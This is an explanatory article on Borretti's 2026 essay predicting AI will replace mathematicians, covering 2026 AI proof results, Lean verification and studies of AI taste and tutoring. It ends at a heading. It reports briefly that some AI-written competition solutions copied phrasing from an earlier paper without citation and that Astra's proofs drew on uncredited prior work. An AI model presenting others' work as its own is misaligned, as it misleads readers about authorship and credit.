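# "Mathematics Without Mathematicians": Fernando Borretti's essay on AI replacing mathematicians

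## The essay and the terms it uses

*Mathematics Without Mathematicians* (2026), by Fernando Borretti, is an essay of about a thousand words on what artificial intelligence will leave for human mathematicians to do. Borretti, a programmer in Australia, published it on his personal blog on 2 August 2026. The day before, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had announced that a model it had not yet released had solved ten open problems in mathematics. Borretti predicts that AI will eventually leave mathematicians nothing essential to do, because AI systems will choose the problems, prove the theorems, organise and teach the results, and put them to use. Most of the essay is a list of the reasons people will give for disagreeing, each with a short account of how it will fail.

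By his own description, Borretti has spent most of his career building backend web services, the server side of websites, and he takes consulting work on databases, compilers and the programming language Rust. He also designs programming languages. PLDB, an online catalogue of programming languages, dates one of his, *Austral*, to 2018. Before a program runs, Austral's compiler rejects it if it uses a database connection after closing it, or opens one and never closes it. This experience is relevant to the essay because software that checks proofs works in much the same way. He mentions no mathematical research in his account of his work, however, and he writes that he knew enough to see the importance of only one of the ten results, in coding theory, and took the word of mathematicians he trusts for the rest.

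The essay belongs to a run of gloomy posts. Shortly before it, Borretti had gone after the hope that hard work, savings or a job at an AI lab would protect anyone once AI does all white-collar work, and he already described that hope as a way of coping. The post directly before the mathematics essay was "When The Future Doesn't Need Us", a title that echoes Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a well-known warning about new technologies from 2000. In September Borretti explained that he had gone from general optimism about AI to extreme concern. Mathematicians had taken up the subject before him: in March 2026 Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, wrote of "existential risks to the livelihoods" of the skilled people whom AI tools appear to replace. (Terence Tao is among the most prominent mathematicians alive.)

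### The eight copes

Borretti's word for each of these reasons is "cope". It is internet slang, a verb turned into a noun, for a belief that someone holds because the alternative hurts. In the essay it means a comforting belief that AI will leave something essential in mathematics to people. The word is loaded, since it diagnoses the believer before any argument about the belief has begun, and a belief can be comforting and also true. Borretti does at least apply it to himself, in the eighth item. Here are the copes in his order, with the gist of his reply to each:

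1. **Moving the goalposts:** whatever AI has just done was never the real test. Borretti calls this one obvious and doesn't argue with it.
2. **People will direct the AIs** towards problems and research areas. AI will have better taste, the ability to judge which problems, definitions and approaches are worth pursuing.
3. **People will teach what AI discovers.** AI will teach better, and nobody will turn up to learn frontier mathematics, the part of the subject where new results appear.
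4. **People will canonise the results,** deciding which ones matter and giving them a settled place in the shared body of mathematics. AI will do this better too.
5. **People will become students of AI mathematics.** The frontier will move further off than anyone can reach in a lifetime of study.
6. **People will have to understand the results.** Other AI systems will use them, so no person needs to.
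7. **People still play chess,** though computers play it far better. Chess is useful only to chess players, and mathematics is useful to all of science.
8. **People will go on doing mathematics on their own.** Very few can keep up any activity for long when nobody else cares about it.

The second, third and fourth copes fail if AI will be better than people at choosing problems, teaching and organising. Borretti offers little evidence for that premise beyond the recent pace of progress. His replies to the last four each need a further claim, respectively about how much a person can learn, competition between firms, the usefulness of mathematics, and human motivation. Any of those claims could be wrong even if the machines become as good as he expects. The eighth cope evidently mattered most to him, since he expanded it in October into a separate essay, *No Man Is an Island* (Borretti, 2026),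 which draws on what has happened to programming. The loss there is partly personal, as Borretti (2026) recalls in *We Won't "Just Hang Out"* that he met many of his friends by writing open-source code.

After the list, Borretti offers a conclusion he means to be cheerful. Nothing that people do is inevitable, he writes, and they can still decide against making themselves obsolete with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. In a note on prediction, he explains that he phrased everything as certain for simplicity, and that the predictions in the list hold if AI keeps improving as it has for about six years. The objection he takes most seriously is that the training methods behind the recent gains may work well only where a computer can check the answer. This objection also weakens his remark near the top of the essay that the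 arguments carry over to other fields and a reader could replace "mathematics" with "botany", because no program can check a claim about plants the way it can check a proof.

### Hilbert's motto, reversed

The essay's web page has a one-line description, the kind shown in link previews: "We must know. We shall not know." It alters a line by David Hilbert, the German mathematician whose list of 23 problems shaped much of twentieth-century mathematics. Hilbert ended a speech in Königsberg on 8 September 1930 with "Wir müssen wissen. Wir werden wissen" ("We must know. We shall know"). He was responding to the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond, who had declared in 1872 that science would never answer certain questions about nature. Hilbert thought that mathematics, at least, had no unsolvable problems. The day before Hilbert's speech, in the same city, the logician Kurt Gödel had announced that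 any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic (and explicit enough for a machine to list) leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute.

In Borretti's version, the "we" in "we shall not know" means human beings. He forecasts that the answers will exist and that a computer will have confirmed they are correct. His version does not depend on du Bois-Reymond or Gödel.

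### What a computer checks when it checks a proof

A conjecture is an unproved mathematical statement that somebody thinks is true. A proof is a chain of steps that each follow logically from the axioms (the starting assumptions) or from earlier results, and a statement that has a proof is a theorem. Examples don't prove a conjecture, however many there are. In 1919 George Pólya suggested that, for any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers up to that limit have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This holds for every limit below 906,150,257, where it fails.

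Mathematicians traditionally check a proof by reading it, which is slow and lets errors through. A proof assistant is software for writing proofs as code, so that a computer can check every step. Lean is the one relevant to the essay. Formalisation is rewriting a statement or proof in a language that a proof assistant can check.

Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. On paper the argument goes: an even number is twice some whole number, so the two numbers are 2a and 2b, and their sum is 2(a + b), which is again twice a whole number. The heart of this in Lean is two lines:

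```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat) : 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) :=
  (Nat.mul_add 2 a b).symm
```

The first line, the statement, names the theorem, declares that a and b are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and gives the claim after the second colon. The second line is the proof. It uses `Nat.mul_add`, the rule for multiplying out a bracket from Lean's built-in library, which gives 2 × (a + b) = 2 × a + 2 × b when applied to 2, a and b. The `.symm` swaps the two sides. Lean compares the resulting equation with the claim and accepts the proof because they match. If the claim had "+ 1" at the end, Lean would stop with an error.

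Programmers call this comparison type checking, and Austral's compiler uses it to catch the misused database connection. In Lean, a statement is a type, a proof is a value, and the proof is correct if the value has that type. A fairly small program, the kernel, makes the final check. Everything else can be unreliable, including the person or program that wrote the proof, because the kernel will reject a bad step. This also makes Lean suitable for training AI models. Writing a Lean proof is a verifiable task, meaning that a computer can check the result automatically, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that pass without a mathematician reading any of them.

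New Lean proofs build on mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean, so they don't have to start from the axioms. *should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied* includes a description of the Xena Project, Kevin Buzzard's effort at Imperial College London to get mathematicians, especially undergraduates, to use Lean. According to that description, "we mathematicians cannot get anywhere without also using mathlib". Borretti writes that AI will build the "cathedral of algebra" on its own, and he links that phrase to mathlib's source code.

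Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't confirm that the formal statement says what its author meant. In the example above the word "even" never appears, and a person has to see that the equation captures the claim about even numbers. That's easy enough with two lines of school algebra, but the gap can hide surprises. Lean accepts this, for instance:

```
example : 3 - 5 = 0 := rfl
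```

(`rfl` tells Lean to calculate both sides and check that they agree.) Lean accepts this because it reads 3 and 5 as natural numbers by default. These include no negatives, so by convention their subtraction stops at zero. An author who meant ordinary subtraction has proved a different statement from the intended one, and the kernel cannot detect the difference. In a research-level theorem, the mistake might be in a definition several layers down. A careful auditor therefore reads the statement and every definition behind it but can skip the proof, which saves a great deal of work when the proof is very long.

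The check also doesn't show why a theorem is true. To understand that, people need a readable proof, meaning one that lets a trained person see why it works. Code that the kernel accepts may not be readable in this sense.

### Deductive closure

In his reply to the fifth cope Borretti imagines AIs going ever deeper into "the deductive closure of mathlib". The deductive closure of a set of axioms is everything that follows from them by logic. Write *A* for the axioms and *A* ⊢ *φ* for "the statement *φ* has a proof from *A*". Then the closure is

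$$\mathrm{Cl}(A)=\{\varphi : A\vdash\varphi\}.$$

The closure is fixed once the axioms and the rules of logic are chosen, so proving a new theorem enlarges only the known part of it. The closure of mathlib is the same as the closure of Lean's own axioms, since everything in mathlib follows from them. Mathlib records the part of that closure that people have written down in Lean so far.

Computing power alone isn't enough to explore the closure, because the closure is infinite and nearly all of it is junk, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. A machine that just listed theorems would produce nothing of interest in any reasonable time. Whoever explores the closure, human or AI, needs some sense of where to look, which is why the argument about taste in the second cope matters so much to the others. The closure also doesn't contain an answer to every question. Assuming Lean's axioms are consistent,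 their closure contains neither the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, nor its negation. To settle it, someone would have to adopt a new axiom, and logic alone doesn't determine which one.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes a number *s* and adds up 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* and so on forever. At *s* = 2, the total is about 1.645. Among ordinary numbers, the sum is finite only when *s* is greater than 1, but in 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to every complex number except 1. (A complex number has a "real" part and an "imaginary" part, so one can plot it as a point on a plane.) The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all those other points lie on a single vertical line, where the real part is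 1/2. People care about this because the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. The link comes from Leonhard Euler, who showed in the eighteenth century that the sum equals a product with one factor for each prime. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of the number one is counting up to.

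By 2021 computers had confirmed the Riemann hypothesis for more than twelve trillion zeros, though Pólya's conjecture shows that such evidence can mislead. mathlib contained a formal statement of the hypothesis well before anyone had a proof, and the statement is short: if zeta of *s* is zero, and *s* is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so mathlib's version has an artificial one there, and the extra condition keeps it out of the claim. An auditor would look for details like this. The hypothesis went without a proof for 167 years. On 21 November 2026, less than four months after his essay, Borretti woke up to the news that a mathematician working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had found a proof and formalised it.

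## The AI results that prompted the essay, May to August 2026

In February 2026, six months before Borretti's essay, Abouzaid, Blumberg and nine other mathematicians tested AI on research mathematics. Solutions to published problems may be in a model's training data, so *First Proof* (2026) used ten questions from the mathematicians' own research whose answers they had never made public. They posted the answers in encrypted form and gave anyone a week to try the questions. According to Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, publicly available models solved two. OpenAI claimed six for an unreleased model, then lowered that to at least five. OpenAI's experts gave the model no proof strategies, but they read its answers and asked it to expand on some. These scores are rough because the organisers enforced no rules about human help and graded nothing.

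The second batch, in June, was much stricter. The organisers ran four systems themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours, and about 30 referees graded the anonymised solutions much as a journal would. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. One solution, about differential equations with random noise, used a different approach from the human proof and impressed the referees. On a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress. The referees also had complaints that mathematicians would repeat in August. The AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in detail and hard ones too briefly. Several solutions to one problem took phrasing and even labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author, without citing it.

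One of the four systems made many calls to public models for each problem. It solved six problems at about $350 each, according to *ProofCouncil* (2026), while a single query to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about $12 a problem and solved four. These tests covered only proofs. The organisers wrote that finding good conjectures and definitions matters at least as much, but that they had no concrete proposal for testing AI on it.

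### The unit-distance and Jacobian disproofs

On 20 May, between the two batches, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős, the Hungarian mathematician who left thousands of open problems. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has nearly 2*n* such pairs, and rescaling the grid so that a more common distance becomes the unit gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every exponent *c* above 1, the count stays below *n*^*c* once *n* is large enough. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit for some *c* above 1.

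AI had already solved a number of Erdős's lesser problems. In the same month a team at Google DeepMind reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the unit-distance result as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The proof used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, people posed the question with only "a straightforward query to a chatbot". Nine mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a streamlined version. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals, "without any hesitation".

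OpenAI had solicited these comments, and another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, left academia in July to work there. But mathematicians also used the result, which is better evidence of its value. Within weeks people had substantially improved it. Four mathematicians then used related techniques to disprove the real-number version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products.

The Jacobian conjecture fell on 19 July, during the World Cup final. It concerns functions that take a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in *x*, *y* and *z*. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches space around each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the function never folds or crushes space locally. The conjecture, which dates in its modern form from 1939, was that such a function can always be reversed, so two points can never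 land in the same place. This function is a counterexample:

$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 2, −16), (1, −1, 5) and (−1, 2, 8) all to (0, 2, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. At (1, −1, 5), for example, 1 + *xy* is 0, so the first coordinate is 0, the second is −1 + 3 = 2 and the third is 2 + 3 − 5 = 0.

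According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the problem to Levent Alpöge, who works at Harvard and at Anthropic. Alpöge gave it to Claude Fable 5 and posted the resulting function on X, and several independent mathematicians then verified it. Andrew Blumberg, one of the First Proof organisers, thought the counterexample was much less of an achievement than a proof would have been, because it mostly shows that there are too many polynomials for people to search alone. Mathew wanted an explanation, saying "it would be nice to be able to tell a story." The counterexample leaves the two-dimensional case open.

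### The ten results of 1 August

Less than two weeks later came the announcement that set Borretti writing, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The results came from an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI called its next major model. In the order of the announcement, they are:

1. A lower ceiling on how densely equal balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. The exponent in the old ceiling dated from 1978.
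2. A lower ceiling on the size of error-correcting codes.
3. A group (a mathematical description of a set of symmetries) that is not "sofic". Nobody had known whether one existed.
4. A disproof of Alain Connes's rigidity conjecture. Connes had proposed that an object called a von Neumann algebra identifies each group of a certain rigid kind, like a fingerprint. Astra found infinitely many different groups with the same fingerprint.
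5. A proof that computing the permanent of a grid of numbers (like the determinant, but with every sign positive) takes more additions and multiplications than anyone had shown before.
6. A theorem about games for two players who share entangled particles but can't talk. If they can't win one game with certainty, their chance of winning many copies at once shrinks exponentially with the number of copies.
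7. A proof that, given a lattice of points in many dimensions, it is hard for a computer to find even roughly the lattice point closest to a given position. Some of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on lattice problems.
8. A proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture. If a convex shape in *n* dimensions has its centre of mass at a grid point and no other grid point inside, its volume is at most (*n* + 1)^*n*/*n*!, which is 4.5 in the plane.
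9. A result on Ramsey numbers. Join every pair of points in a set with a line in one of *k* colours. With two colours, six points always force a triangle of a single colour, and with three colours it takes 17. Astra proved that the number needed grows faster than any exponential in *k*.
10. Counterexamples to two conjectures about how many links a network can have while avoiding certain patterns.

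### The coding-theory result

The second item is the one whose importance Borretti could see for himself. A binary code of length *n* is a set of strings, called codewords, each made of *n* zeros and ones. The distance between two codewords is the number of positions where they differ, and the minimum distance of the code is the smallest distance between any two of them. Here is a code of length 5 with four codewords:

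```
00000   11100   00111   11011
```

Any two of these differ in at least three positions, so the minimum distance is 3. Suppose someone sends 11100 and noise flips the third digit, so that 11000 arrives. That string is one flip from 11100 and at least two from every other codeword, so the receiver can correct the error. This requires redundancy: choosing among four codewords conveys two bits but takes five digits, so the rate of this code is 2/5. No code of length 5 with minimum distance 3 has more than four codewords, so this is the highest rate possible for that length and distance.

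For long codes, coding theorists fix the minimum distance as a fraction δ of the length and ask for the highest possible rate, *R*(δ). The largest code then has roughly 2^(*Rn*) codewords. An argument from the 1950s guarantees a rate of at least 1 − *H*(δ), where *H* is the binary entropy function below. In 1977 Robert McEliece, Eugene Rodemich, Howard Rumsey and Lloyd Welch proved an upper limit:

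$$R(\delta)\le H\!\left(\tfrac12-\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}\right),\qquad H(x)=-x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x).$$

They also proved a more complicated version, which is stricter when δ is below about 0.273. Nobody improved on the two versions for nearly fifty years, and Weisstein, in *Binary Code*, lists OpenAI's exponent as the first better general one since.

Barg (2026), in *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds*, explains the new idea by rewriting the old proof. There, each codeword gets its own line in a space of about 2^(*H*(*a*)*n*) dimensions, for a suitable number *a*. Codewords that differ in many positions have lines pointing in quite different directions, and only so many such lines fit. OpenAI's proof gives each codeword a whole subspace, with about 2^(*H*(*b*)*n*) dimensions. Each codeword takes up more room, so fewer fit. The resulting limit, as MathWorld's *McEliece-Rodemich-Rumsey-Welch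 Bound* sets it out, is the lowest value of *H*(*a*) − *H*(*b*) over all 0 ≤ *b* < *a* ≤ 1/2 that satisfy

$$\frac{2(a-b)(1-a-b)}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}>1-2\delta.$$

Setting *b* = 0 shrinks the subspaces back to lines and gives the 1977 formula. OpenAI combined this with a second new limit, which is stronger for small δ. Gay, Jeronimo and Liu (2026), in *The Honeycomb Framework for Code Bounds*, calculated the old and new limits numerically. The table shows three of their distances, next to the rate that the argument from the 1950s guarantees:

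| δ | Guaranteed rate | Best 1977 limit | OpenAI's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5310 | 0.6927 | 0.6926 |
| 0.25 | 0.1887 | 0.3537 | 0.3504 |
| 0.40 | 0.0290 | 0.0815 | 0.0813 |

These differences are small, but the rates are exponents, so the reduction factor grows exponentially with the code's length, *n*. In this sense the result is "exponentially improved", as OpenAI described it. At δ = 0.25, the ceiling on the number of codewords falls from about 2^(0.3537*n*) to about 2^(0.3504*n*). Ignoring smaller correction terms, that is a reduction by a factor of about 10 for codes of length 1,000 and about 10 billion for length 10,000. The improvement still closes only about a fiftieth of the gap between the ceiling and the guaranteed rate. Barg calls it "small but conceptually important".

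Alrabiah and Guruswami (2026), both at Berkeley, say in *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels* that they had also beaten the 1977 limits, before OpenAI's announcement. They imagined sending each codeword through a noisy channel whose output is a quantum state. If every code with a given minimum distance can be decoded over that channel, no such code can have a rate above the channel's capacity. Barg proved that the first of their two limits is identical to the formula above. Alrabiah and Guruswami developed the approach over a long period with several public GPT models, one of which, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, suggested the channel that beat the old limit. By the end of August, Gay and colleagues had lowered the limit at δ = 0.25 again, to 0.3496.

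### Non-sofic groups

Many mathematicians ranked the third result highest, according to 量子位's Chinese news report *OpenAI新模型连破10道数学难题，2000美元把数学变成了点击游戏* (2026). A shuffle of a deck of cards is a symmetry of the deck, and doing one shuffle after another gives a third shuffle. Roughly, a group is sofic if shuffles of large finite decks can imitate it as closely as one likes. This means that, for any finite part of the group, one can assign a shuffle to each element so that the shuffles combine as the elements do for nearly every card, and the shuffle for every element except the one that does nothing moves nearly every card.

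Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea of sofic groups in 1999. Every group anyone examined turned out to be sofic, but nobody could prove that all groups are, and mathematicians came to rely on the property in several fields. Astra's exception comes from the invertible elements of the binary Leavitt algebra. 量子位 quotes a mathematician with a doctorate from Caltech who called the problem Fields Medal material.

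### How OpenAI produced and checked the results

OpenAI says that the tokens (units of text) Astra needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it already sold. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) takes this as the total for all ten, as OpenAI's wording suggests. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, takes it as the cost of each. If $2,000 is the total, a solution cost about $200 on average, less than the $350 per problem that one system cost in First Proof. The figure leaves out failed attempts, the development of the model and the work after the solutions were found.

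OpenAI's staff later used Astra to turn its arguments into manuscripts totaling 249 pages, and the model then wrote a version of each proof in Lean. Lean uses the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof. OpenAI's code doesn't contain it, which is good evidence that the proofs are complete. Mathematicians still had to confirm that the formal statements match the open problems. OpenAI also released the model's own account of how it found each solution.

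OpenAI published only its successes. Noam Brown, one of its researchers, acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems and failed, though without spending much on each. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many. Ten successes in twelve attempts would mean something very different from ten in a thousand. Willison also wanted to see the prompts, which would show how much guidance the model had received.

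There was no comparison with existing models either, so Alpöge ran one. He reported that within a day Claude Fable 5 had solved five of the ten problems (numbers 4 to 8 in the list above), working autonomously from a generic prompt with no internet access. The blogger thezvi included his posts in a collection of reactions, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Alpöge works for a competitor, and he knew that each of these problems had a solution within reach of an AI model, which OpenAI had not known when it chose them. Even so, the test suggests that models already on sale could do much of this once somebody asked the right question. That strengthens Borretti's case, since the ability didn't depend on one secret model.

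### "No progress on the main result"

In the announcement, OpenAI first said that the ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". It later removed this claim about earlier work, and the page now describes each result as one that "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem".

Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step in the non-sofic proof combines ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, which contradicts the original claim that the problem had been at a standstill. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, blamed that claim on the company's "big PR machine" and thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the papers in the manuscript. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University made the more serious charge that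 the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, which OpenAI presented as its own. He called this research misconduct. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. The complaints don't cast doubt on the proofs, but they make the results look more dependent on earlier work. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the non-sofic argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

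Mathematicians had anticipated this sort of dispute. After the unit-distance result, 16 of them published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. In the declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, they ask researchers to disclose their use of AI, credit earlier work and publish in peer-reviewed outlets, and they warn against announcing results before other mathematicians can evaluate them through formal channels. OpenAI mentioned the signers respectfully in its announcement and met the request for disclosure, stating plainly that the system had generated the arguments and that claiming human authorship would be misleading. But it announced all ten results on its own website before any had been peer reviewed.

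### What mathematicians made of it

Thomas Bloom, who runs the main database of Erdős problems, called the new results "big news", and SiliconANGLE reports that he rated them above the unit-distance disproof, which he had helped to verify. He had reason to be suspicious. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, when it had only found existing solutions in the literature, and Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman was more cautious about the new results, saying that 1 August was far from the most important day in the history of mathematics, though he thought such a day might come soon.

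In 2016 Henry Yuen, a quantum computing theorist, proved a weaker form of the sixth result, in which the players' chance of winning falls more slowly, and he had always meant to return to the full version. A month before the announcement he tried GPT-5.5 on it and made little progress. Astra's proof starts where his paper left off. In his comments, which thezvi reproduces, he presumed that the proof was correct and thought he might need an afternoon to check the calculations. But he couldn't see why anyone would have tried this approach, or what else it might be good for. "Yes, there's a Lean proof," he wrote. "But that doesn't give me any understanding." The manuscript covered the routine setup at length and introduced the crucial step deep in the paper, without drawing attention to it.

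Daniel Litt, another mathematician, made a bet with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu in March 2025. Besiroglu bet, at 3:1 odds in his favour, that within five years AI would produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals* at $100,000 or less each. None of the ten results strictly met the terms, but Litt conceded. He said that he had been wrong about what such a paper would require and that it was "just a matter of time".

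## The essay's case that AI will direct, teach, organise and outrun human mathematics

Borretti dismisses the first cope, moving the goalposts, without argument. He doesn't distinguish people who said in 2024 that settling a famous conjecture would take real mathematical ability, and now say it takes none, from people who never thought proofs were the whole of mathematics. Only the first group has moved the goalposts. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that a mathematician's job is to advance human understanding, and that theorems are only part of it. Abouzaid and colleagues took a similar view in June, before any of the ten results. The next four copes appeal to this work beyond proofs, so they need separate answers, and Borretti answers each one.

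### Choosing the problems

The second cope, that people will direct the AIs, was in print before the essay. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper from July, suggests that mathematicians will spend less time on procedures and more on "deciding which problems are worth attention". Written out in full, Borretti's reply goes like this:

1. AI will come to have better taste and intuition than people.
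2. After that, an AI following a person's directions will get worse results than an AI left alone with a proof checker.
3. Whoever pays for the computing wants the best results.
4. So nobody will want people to give directions.

Nearly everything depends on the first premise, which is harder to establish than a claim about proving. No program can check whether a problem was well chosen the way Lean checks a proof, because a problem's worth emerges over years, through what other people do with the answer. Developers can train models on a substitute. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes training models to judge and propose ideas using the research community's preferences, as shown by citations. A model trained this way learns which ideas people cited, which partly reflects fashion.

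The tests of AI taste published so far mostly address the question indirectly. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature of four areas of computer science as it stood at the end of 2025. They then compared the proposals with the papers that researchers in those areas published between January and August 2026, using how well those papers matched one another as a baseline. The agents reached 18% of that baseline on ideas and about 26% on cited literature. They often arrived at the same problems as people but seldom at the same concrete approach.

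A researcher with better taste than everyone else would also score badly on agreement with the crowd, so Zhong and colleagues asked experts to compare AI proposals with human papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the proposals below the papers, especially on their chance of success, and rated the proposals that resembled no human paper lowest. This is evidence against the idea that the agents had spotted good directions that people missed. But the models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which are small and cheap, so the result is weak evidence about a system like Astra.

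*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested stronger models, gives a very different impression. It set eight research tasks in AI development to 24 human experts and 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, and measured how much experimental computing each model needed to match the best expert's score. A model that needed half as much has a multiplier of two. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. However, the research problem in each task was already fixed, so the tasks tested the choice of experiments but not the choice of problems. The two skills may well improve together, but nobody has shown that they do.

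In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics, and 12 AI models, to rate contest maths problems and variants of them for interest and difficulty. The models predicted the people's average ratings of interest fairly well, and the best did about as well as one half of the people predicted the other half. Within one person's ratings, difficulty accounted for a little under half of the variation in interest, on average. For the reasoning models it accounted for 90% or more, so they came close to equating interest with difficulty, which would be a weakness in directing research. However, the models were of the generation of GPT-5 and o3, and contest problems are very different from research programmes.

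AI models have done poorly at judging scientific ideas. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared several AI judges with 25,139 expert ratings, and none had a correlation with the experts above 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two rated AI-written hypotheses as clearly more novel than the scientists' own, which the expert ratings did not support. An AI director with that bias would tend to favour problems that other AIs had proposed.

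So the premise looks false for the models in these tests. But most of them were well behind the best available by late 2026, and TasteVal suggests that a related skill is improving quickly. The AI systems that found results in August and September with little human direction are closer to what Borretti had in mind.

### Teaching the results

If frontier mathematics has no human audience, as Borretti predicts, the third cope fails regardless of whether humans or AIs teach better. But that prediction depends on his replies to later copes, because there will be no audience only if people can't reach the frontier or have no reason to go there. His remaining claim is that AIs will be better teachers, and there is evidence on this from randomised trials, at least with beginners.

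*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller, Klales and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with a physics class at Harvard. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), nearly 200 students took part in the autumn of 2023. One group worked through a lesson at home with the tutor while the other had an instructor-led lesson in class, and the groups swapped the following week. The researchers reported that median gains with the tutor were more than double those in class. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning: a re-analysis* (2026) traces the doubling to the researchers' odd choice to subtract the same overall pre-test median from every final score. When each student's final score is compared with their own pre-test score, the median gain is 1.58 points with the tutor and 1.21 in class, an advantage of about 30% for the tutor.

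*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial in which 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools learned mathematics on an online platform. After help from Google's model, pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so the model may have had no real advantage. A human tutor read each of the model's messages before the pupil saw it and changed about a quarter of them.

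*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run for the company Handshake AI. Its 2,383 participants took practice tests for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, before and after an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, a human tutor, or unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did and 0.58 points less than human tutoring, a gap well inside the margin the researchers had set for calling the two kinds of tutoring equivalent. They couldn't establish equivalence for the verbal questions alone. One of the AI tutors that matched the human ones cost under seven cents a session, while the researchers priced a human tutor at $75 an hour.

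These trials support "about as good" more than "better", though at seven cents, about as good may be enough to take most of the paid work. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) collects studies of AI in mathematics teaching and is updated every two months. In the November version, which covers 37 studies, AI raised results by an average of 0.52 standard deviations, a large effect in education. The average was 0.68 where AI supplemented a teacher and 0.09 (interval −0.35 to 0.52) where it replaced the teacher, which is what Borretti predicts. Only four studies tested replacement, so this is weak evidence against him.

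How much students learn with AI also depends on how they use it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. Students with access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. The gains lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write the essay. Contractor and Reyes also cite a trial in which software developers who used AI to learn a new programming library later did substantially worse on a test taken without it.

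All of this concerns material that people have taught for years, or at least written about clearly, whereas an AI teaching its own discovery has no textbook to draw on. The referees in June and Henry Yuen in August both complained that AI-written proofs dwelt on the routine parts and hurried through the hard ones, which is roughly the opposite of good teaching.

### Building the canon

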